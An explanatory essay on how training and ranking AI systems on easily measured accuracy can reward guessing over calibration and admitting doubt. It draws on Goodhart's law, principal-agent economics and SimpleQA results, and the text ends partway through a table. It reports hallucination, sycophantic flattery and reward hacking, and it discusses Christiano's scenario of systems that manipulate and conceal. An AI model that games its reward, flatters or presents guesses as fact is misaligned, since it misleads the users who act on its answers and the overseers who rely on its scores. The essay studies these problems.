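# Easily measured metrics and user-oriented goals in AI design: accuracy, speed and cost against calibration and admitting uncertainty

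## What an AI system is optimised for and what its users need

Developers build AI systems by adjusting them, or choosing between versions, to improve some number. For a system that answers questions, the number is usually the share of test questions it gets right, its speed or its running cost. People who act on the answers also need to know how far to trust each one, so the system's stated confidence has to match how often it is right. "I don't know" often serves them better than a made-up answer, and they may also want to see where a claim came from. These properties are harder to score and therefore harder to train for.

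Two invented systems put some figures on the problem. Each gets the same 100 factual questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 75 |
| Right | 70 | 66 |
| Wrong | 30 | 9 |
| Declined | 0 | 25 |
| Time per question | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Source the user can check | None | With each answer |

System A has higher accuracy, the share of all questions a system answers correctly, at 70% to System B's 66%. A declined question counts as not correct, so System B's 25 refusals lower its accuracy as much as 25 mistakes would. System A also has lower latency, the time a user waits for a response. System B's coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 75%, but 88% of its answers are right, against 70% for System A. Per 100 questions, a user who switches from A to B gets four fewer right answers and 21 fewer wrong ones, and waits three seconds longer per question.

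Which system a user should want depends on how serious a mistake would be. Somebody settling a bet over dinner may choose differently from somebody checking whether two medicines are safe together. The table doesn't show how serious a mistake would be, or whether anybody opens System B's sources.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained (declined to answer) on the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI counts the wrong answers as hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

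### How a language model answers, and where numbers shape it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" has nearly all the probability. After a question about the birthday of a little-known person, the probability may be spread across hundreds of dates, but the software still picks one, and the resulting sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Paris. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, which the model produces only if training has made it likely. Some products run a web search before the model answers. Reasoning models write out lengthy working first, which often improves the answer but makes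 users wait longer.

Training adjusts the billions of internal settings, called parameters, that determine these probabilities. Developers use a numerical measure to guide their work at four points: pretraining, later training by reward, selection among candidate models, and product tests after release.

Pretraining runs the model over an enormous body of text and scores it on how much probability it gave to the token that came next. The score is called loss or, in a slightly different form, perplexity, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as the source of most of what modern AI can do, and says other techniques mostly harness the intelligence it produces. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's figures for 13 models on the same held-out sample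 of the company's own code, and found the loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A model with a lower loss predicts text better, and much text is true. But the text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI points out, so the loss does not measure truth as such.

Developers can also choose pretraining text to suit a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method for doing this with a chosen set of benchmarks. *OPUS* (2026) ranks documents by how closely they resemble a benchmark's examples, keeps the top 30 million tokens' worth, and uses that sample throughout training to decide which data to train the model on next. A decent argument for the practice is that benchmarks reflect what people judged to be useful tasks, so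 text that resembles a wide range of them ought to be broadly valuable. BETR has a mode that targets many benchmarks while holding back the ones used for the final evaluation. But the argument covers only what the benchmarks test. If none of them gives credit for admitting ignorance, the selection process does not favour text that admits it.

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave much like an assistant. Developers then have it produce answers, score each one, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. For maths problems with known solutions, or code that has to pass a set of tests, a program can check each answer and give a reward if it is correct. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

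Choosing between candidates shapes what users get, even though it changes no parameters. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, note that much of the progress in language models comes from comparing options and deciding which architecture, body of text or training recipe to adopt. A developer choosing between datasets may train a small model on each and keep the dataset whose model scores best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) presents two case studies of this kind of decision, in which seemingly minor changes to the evaluation set-up led to very different choices. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat evaluation scores as something developers in effect optimise throughout development, whatever the scores' official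 purpose.

The last of these choices concerns finished models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in one month before releasing Llama 4, under an unstated policy that let a few companies try many versions and publish only the best score. Each score depends partly on luck, so the best of 27 will tend to overstate the model's quality. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team disclosed this and checked the effect in simulations and by submitting their own variants.

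After release, developers track how people use a system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it added a router, a component that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder reported that the company then withdrew the router for free users and for those on its cheaper Go plan. A source familiar with the matter attributed the withdrawal to a fall in daily active users, one of OpenAI's main measures of success, as reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question. Cost was also a factor, because reasoning increases the amount spent on computation for each query. OpenAI said it made the change because these users preferred the standard chat experience.

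One anonymous source is weak evidence for the cause. If the account is right, users may have weighed better answers against the wait and sensibly chosen speed, or they may have left without ever learning which answers were better. The number of daily users would be the same in both cases.

### Goals, proxies and targets

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor. The goal is for the user to see a doctor if the rash needs one and stay at home if it does not. This is a user-oriented goal, meaning one that matters because it helps the user decide or act well, whether or not it is easy to measure. Nobody can observe the outcome of millions of conversations, so a developer might measure accuracy on medical exam questions instead. That accuracy is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is harder to measure. A proxy becomes an optimisation target once training,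 model selection or product decisions push it up or down. If a team reports the exam score but trains and chooses its models on other grounds, the score is a proxy but not a target.

A metric can be both an optimisation target and a proxy for a goal. Pretraining loss is designed as a target, but Pachocki proposes also using it as a proxy, to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Patel and colleagues tried loss in a similar role, ranking reasoning models from different families. The ranking's agreement with the models' performance was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A proxy built from the probabilities that models gave to expert-written solutions reached 0.81. A quantity can therefore work well for training a model and still be a poor guide to how finished models compare. This does not refute Pachocki, whose data track one company's base models before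 any training by reward. Optimising a proxy may also weaken any link it had to the goal, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

Developers do write down user-oriented goals. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. To train a model towards this goal, developers will usually have to turn some part of it into a score, and the result depends heavily on which part they choose.

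### What makes a metric easy

Accuracy on a benchmark is about as easy as measurement gets. A program compares each answer with an answer key, at little cost, within seconds, and nobody disputes the result. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train for:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
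- the check tracks real quality closely
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, beyond a simple pass or fail

Wei says that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four. Most lack the ranking, but averaging over many questions supplies it. The "law" in the title is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because quick and reliable checks let a model learn more from each training step. Wei generalises from the history of the field and offers no formal test. If the law holds, models will improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

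A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. A single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated, because a claim made at 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Measuring calibration takes many answers at each level of confidence. Even then, the result can mislead, because it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones. If System A were right 70% of the time and attached "70% sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its user couldn't tell which answers to distrust.

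Counting how often a system declines to answer is simple, but deciding whether it should have declined requires a value judgement about how harmful an error would have been. An answer key does not contain that judgement. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They point out that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify how large the differences are. Someone has to assign values to these differences before the ranking can be used to score answers.

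How well a system helps users assess sources is even harder to measure, because it depends on what people do. A program can confirm that a link works, and perhaps that the linked passage supports the claim, but researchers have to observe people to find out whether they open the link, judge the source sensibly and reject the answer when they should. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and a system can encourage it even if all its links work. Studies of users are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) evaluates language models that play the part of users. Its human check so far consists of ten tasks read from end to end and 50 further judgements reviewed by one author. The paper calls for a blinded study with human raters next, and recommends its score as a complement to tests with real users, not a replacement.

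Ease of measurement is a matter of degree, and it can change. Wei observes that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, makes a tedious check quick. Calibration has already become somewhat easier to measure. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports a calibration error next to its accuracy figure. How much good calibration helps a user is still hard to observe. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the worst possible error, though it never hallucinates.

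Some of the easiest things to measure are also things users want, such as correct answers and quick ones. Users also mind false answers. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, invited everyone with an account to be interviewed by a version of the chatbot, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Asked what worried them about AI, 27% named hallucinations, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, ahead of the 22% who named lost jobs and the loss of human autonomy. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude and were interviewed by it, so the percentages may not apply to the general public. The percentages are also compatible with the story of OpenAI's router, because someone can name hallucinations as their main worry about AI and still close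 the window on an answer that takes two minutes.

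## Why optimising what is easy to measure can erode what is not

Training a system to be accurate can make it worse at admitting doubt, even if nobody wants that to happen. The general argument for expecting this is older than chatbots and owes a lot to economics:

1. A worker or an AI system has a limited supply of something useful, such as effort, training time or model capacity.
2. Rewards depend only on the attribute that somebody measures.
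3. An unmeasured attribute needs some of the same supply.
4. The supply therefore goes to the measured attribute, and the unmeasured one ends up below the level that would be best overall.

Suppose a team has 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy, which its managers measure, and helping users judge when to trust an answer, which they don't measure. The value to users is √m + √u, where m is the measured effort and u the unmeasured effort. The square roots mean each extra unit spent on the same task adds less than the one before.

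| Effort on accuracy (m) | Effort on trust (u) | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

A team whose bonus depends only on accuracy spends all 10 units on it and produces a value of 3.16. An even split produces 4.47, which is 41% more. Moving one unit from accuracy to the neglected task recovers nearly two-thirds of the difference, because the first unit spent on a task is worth the most. The result depends on these diminishing returns. If the value were m + u, every split would produce 10, and focusing only on accuracy would not make users worse off.

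Design goals can compete for limited training, developer time and user attention. Larger models relax some of these limits, but some goals would conflict even with unlimited capacity, because a system can't both answer a question and decline it. Accuracy scoring gives no credit for declining, so guessing always scores at least as well. Accuracy and calibration may compete for training effort, but a single answer can serve both if the system gives its best answer and adds, for example, that it is only 60% sure.

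The premise about rewards rarely holds in full. Developers use several scores, and a reward based on people's preferences may encourage clarity or tact even if nobody has defined them. It may also encourage flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Putting everything that matters into the reward would solve the problem if it were possible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts. Both can only partly translate their goals into terms that guide another's behaviour.

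The argument also assumes that accuracy and honesty about doubt compete. Economists call tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) relates this distinction to the different qualities of an AI system's output. If accuracy and honesty about doubt are complements, rewarding accuracy may help both.

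### Workers with several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist.

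In their model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a commission on measured performance. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task by weighing the pay against the burden of the effort. Measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, so an employer who raises the commission must also compensate the worker for a less predictable income.

Now suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one. The best commission is a fraction whose top line is

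B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator grows with the noise and with the worker's dislike of risk. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the best commission, possibly below zero. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly.

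Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance, the best has no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage, the contractor will work a certain amount anyway and has no preference about how to divide the time, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put every hour into finishing on time, because an hour of care earns nothing extra.

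The proof needs some strong assumptions:

- attention comes from a single pool, so an hour on one task makes an hour on the other just as much costlier as it would more of the same
- the homeowner can't measure care at all
- a job done without care is worthless, however punctual
- the contractor does some work without a bonus

The last of these matters a great deal. In the toy case, a worker on a fixed wage who put in only 5 units of effort, evenly split, would produce 3.16, the same as a worker whose bonus led them to put in 10 units, all on the measured task. A bonus therefore has to more than double total effort to beat the fixed wage. If people did almost nothing without a bonus, even one that rewarded only the measured task would be worth paying.

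*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this economics to AI alignment and describes the structure of the performance metric there as uniquely transparent. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) takes a principal-agent approach to the narrower problem of how to combine the items in a benchmark. The analogy between workers and models is inexact, because a model earns no wage and doesn't worry about an unpredictable income. Its closest equivalent to voluntary effort is whatever useful behaviour it learned in pretraining, before training by reward. If that includes some readiness to express doubt, a strong reward for accuracy could remove it, while a weak one might leave it intact.

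Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could try something similar by training one model to answer and another to judge whether the answer is good enough to show, but would still have to find a way to train the judge.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the 2:1, an upper-second-class degree. The more people expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes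 between them. Because Strathern's wording allows no exceptions, it is easier to remember than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency, but also harder to defend.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. Any imperfect score is partly noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If models' true accuracies form a bell curve around 60%, and a test adds random error with the same spread, a model that scores 70% will have a true accuracy of about 65% on average. Picking it is still a good decision, since 65% beats 60%, but the score overstates its accuracy. The private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena raised the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes's rule can be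 used to calculate how much to discount the score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which anybody checked the proxy. Suppose that among ordinary answers with up to three citations, those with more citations are more reliable. If a developer rewards citations and the system starts supplying thirty, the old relationship may not hold for these answers, which nobody has examined. Developers get less warning of this than of regressional Goodhart, because the proxy can work well until the system leaves the checked range and then fail sharply.

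A proxy can also have the same cause as the goal without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) may learn to favour length. Selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, since length does correlate with quality in the data.

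Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. A benchmark's organisers want to identify the most capable model, while a developer wants first place and can get it by training on the test questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a similar case, in which a geography teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. An AI system in training may likewise game the measure used to reward it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out in 2022 because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate their reward. By 2026, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* cited a practitioner who considered reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, the central challenge for AI agents.

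It is debatable whether all four categories should be called Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional one doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems right, because a noisy score that still picks better models has not collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves accept that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. The distinctions still matter in practice, because discounting a score corrects for luck but not for a developer having trained on the test.

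### How large the loss can become

In the toy case, the damage stops at 3.16. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such damage has no limit. They imagine a world with L attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is better. Resources are finite, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a fixed goal that includes only J of the attributes (J < L), and the machine pursues it indefinitely.

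If this process settles down at all, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Were there any of it left, the machine could trade a little for more of a mentioned attribute and raise its score. That alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the person's overall utility falls below any level you care to name:

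- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, for every u)
- at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough for things to become very bad before it reaches its minimum

The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because without it disaster is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete goal. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to satisfy the condition.

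Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

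For systems that answer questions, the damage depends largely on how far the unmeasured attribute can fall. A system can't admit ignorance less often than never, so that loss is limited, but the harm to people who act on an invented drug dose can be much greater. The theorem also assumes a fixed goal and endless optimisation, whereas developers replace benchmarks and end training runs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions helps. If the machine can leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when the person's utility also rises. The person can also keep revising the goal to mention whichever attributes currently matter most. Each short period of optimisation then raises the person's utility, provided the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough for the person to keep up. This is no longer guaranteed once the most important unmentioned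 attribute matters as much as the mentioned ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution). Harm is more likely when this tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form.

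*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Avoiding it requires the gap between metric and goal to have a thinner tail than the goal itself, and nobody can inspect that tail when people's preferences are so complex and vary so much with context. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise, since they can't tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Not knowing the tail is a decent reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and it doesn't settle how strict the limit should be.

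### The long-run argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Persuading someone, he argues, is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true, and reducing their feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge. Testing many ways for a chatbot to persuade people quickly shows which ones work, but whether the chatbot has helped them understand something may not become clear for years, if ever.

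Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want, because it makes trial and error far more powerful. For a while, people would notice the failures and improve the proxies. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, and repairs would also depend on trial and error aimed at something measurable. Companies would still report profits and police forces would still report falling complaints, but increasingly because of manipulation and concealment. He doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

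This forecast rests on general reasoning, not experiment. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though its author doesn't consider any of the objections decisive. It argues that the scenario depends heavily on the premise that easily measured goals have a much larger advantage over hard-to-measure ones in machine learning than they do among people and their institutions. If AI is nearly as good at pursuing hard-to-measure goals as easily measured ones, the gap doesn't widen much.

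Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought the slow decline would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo things like maximising clicks on Facebook. Without such AI, he thought, they would lose control almost completely. Christiano's own median expectation, given earlier in the exchange, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's hopeful case requires people to recognise fairly well-aligned AI, and alignment is hard to measure too.

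### When people take the measure for the goal

Developers who remember that accuracy is a stand-in can make allowances for it, but people can forget. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term surrogation for managers' tendency to treat a measure as the thing it represents. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may come to treat the satisfaction survey score as satisfaction itself. In two experiments, the tendency was strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and weaker when it depended on several.

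*Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and cognitive effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even when pay didn't depend on it. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were less prone to surrogation.

The usual business example is the American bank Wells Fargo. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it measured this by cross-selling, or selling existing customers more products. The bank came to pursue the metric instead of the strategy, which led to a major scandal over fraudulent accounts. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's *preventing metrics from replacing your strategy*, the bank has since moved to a range of customer-focused measures.

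These studies are about managers, so applying them to AI developers is an extrapolation, though not a large one, since developers also make decisions while looking at a few prominent numbers. If the findings carry over, a benchmark could distort a team's judgement even when nobody's bonus depends on it, and a team that chose for itself which user needs to pursue might be less vulnerable.

### The case for measuring anyway

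An imperfect measure may still be better than none. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends metrics, and quotes the historian Jerry Muller, a prominent critic, as saying that the trouble is "not metrics, but metric fixation". The arithmetic of regressional Goodhart supports this, because a noisy test still picks out better models. So does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, in which optimising the proxy helps at first. But a team watching only the proxy can't tell when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after users begin to lose. The team therefore needs another check that it doesn't optimise, even if that check is expensive and run rarely.

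Measured and unmeasured qualities also often improve together. If each of the 10 units of effort in the earlier example does half as much for trust when spent on accuracy as when spent on trust directly, putting everything into accuracy is the best choice. It gives 5.40, while an even split gives 4.97. If the spillover is only a tenth of a unit, accuracy alone gives 4.16 and the best split gives 4.59. Accuracy alone becomes the best choice when the spillover reaches about 0.38 of a unit.

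So the size of the spillover matters more than whether one exists, and it will differ from one quality to another. A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to make things up, so improving accuracy probably reduces fabrication somewhat. But the two OpenAI models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA had very different error rates, because one declined to answer much more often than the other.

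The remaining objection is that human judgement is biased too. Assessors who mark written accounts will disagree with each other, much as judges of a music competition do, and a developer who abandons benchmarks may end up following the opinions of whoever is most senior. This is a good reason to keep benchmarks, but a weaker reason to attach strong rewards to one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage required the homeowner to be able to tell the contractor how to divide the time, but not to be free of bias. A developer who weakens the reward for accuracy likewise has to decide what the model should do instead, including how sure it should be before it answers.

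## How scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accuracy scoring does not penalize mistakes. A right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering gives the higher average score whenever p is above zero.

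OpenAI gives the example of asking a model for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would give, on average, about 10 right answers and 3,640 false birthdays. A model that always answers "I don't know" would give no false birthdays, but it would score zero for accuracy and rank below the model that guesses.

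Kalai and colleagues proved in Nature in April 2026 that, under accuracy scoring, some guess always scores better on average than abstaining, whatever a model believes about the answer. They assume that there are a finite number of plausible answers and that at least one of them earns the point. The answers' chances of being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero of earning the point. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which published an earlier version as a preprint in September 2025. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that the proof also applies to models that search the web, because a search will sometimes fail to settle the question.

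The proof covers declining to answer, which is only one way to express doubt. A grader that just compares answers with a key will mark "probably 10 September, but I'm not sure" correct if the date is right, so the hedge doesn't change the score.

### The price of a mistake

The classic remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. Suppose a mistake loses L points. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

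p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t, the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. With L = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so a model has to be right three times out of four to break even.

| Points lost for a mistake (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
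|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This is a slip, and the Nature article uses 3.)

An examiner can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and abstaining earns t, a model should again answer only when it is more than t sure. Kalai and colleagues chose this version for their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The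 Missing "I Don't Know"* that, once rescaled, all such schemes differ only in their threshold, provided abstaining earns less than a right answer and at least as much as a mistake.

That choice can reverse a ranking. System A, from the invented example at the start, got 70 questions right and 30 wrong, while System B got 66 right and 9 wrong. At L = 1, System B leads by 57 points to 40, and at L = 3 by 39 to −20. At L = 9 both score below zero, so a user would be better off with a system that declined every question. System A leads only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about a fifth of the credit for a right answer.

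The threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, and worked out how its error and rejection rates are related.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked whether any of ten prominent benchmarks gave credit for uncertainty. They took the benchmarks from four leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test.

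Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for example, presents real software problems and checks whether the model's fix passes a set of tests. A fix that fails scores the same as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore earn some credit, but less than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

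Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked them for their influence. HELM includes hundreds of tests, and "I don't know" is the right answer on some of them, but its featured leaderboard leaves these out. Ravikumar found the same pattern in four other well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), none of which rewards abstention. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a model that knows none of the answers would score 25% on average by guessing and 0% by abstaining.

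Automated grading can increase the reward for guessing. Several of the ten benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics, so a guess can earn the point without being correct.

### Two models with similar accuracy

The same researchers ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Their figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI had published in 2025, but the pattern is the same.

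| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Share of its answers that were right | 43% | 21% |
| Net score (L = 1) | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score at L = 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

GPT-5-mini trails o4-mini by 4.6 percentage points on accuracy but leads by 51.4 on net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. If a right answer adds one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever a wrong answer deducts more than about a twelfth of a point. Neither model does well in absolute terms, because a system that declined every question would have a net score of zero.

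Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test, but told the models that abstaining would earn nothing, so they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first test had therefore come from declining more often, not from knowing less.

GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. This estimate is rough because some of its other answers may also have changed between runs, but it suggests that the model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

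### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

Suppose a developer finds a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores would encourage the developer to use it. Their safeguard was a consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they don't, the system abstains.

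The check is based on the idea that a model will tend to repeat an answer it knows, but may give a different answer each time if it is guessing. The test used SimpleQA and four models from different companies. The table gives each model's score in percentage points, without and then with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to always guess | Net score, told the rule for L = 1 |
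|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

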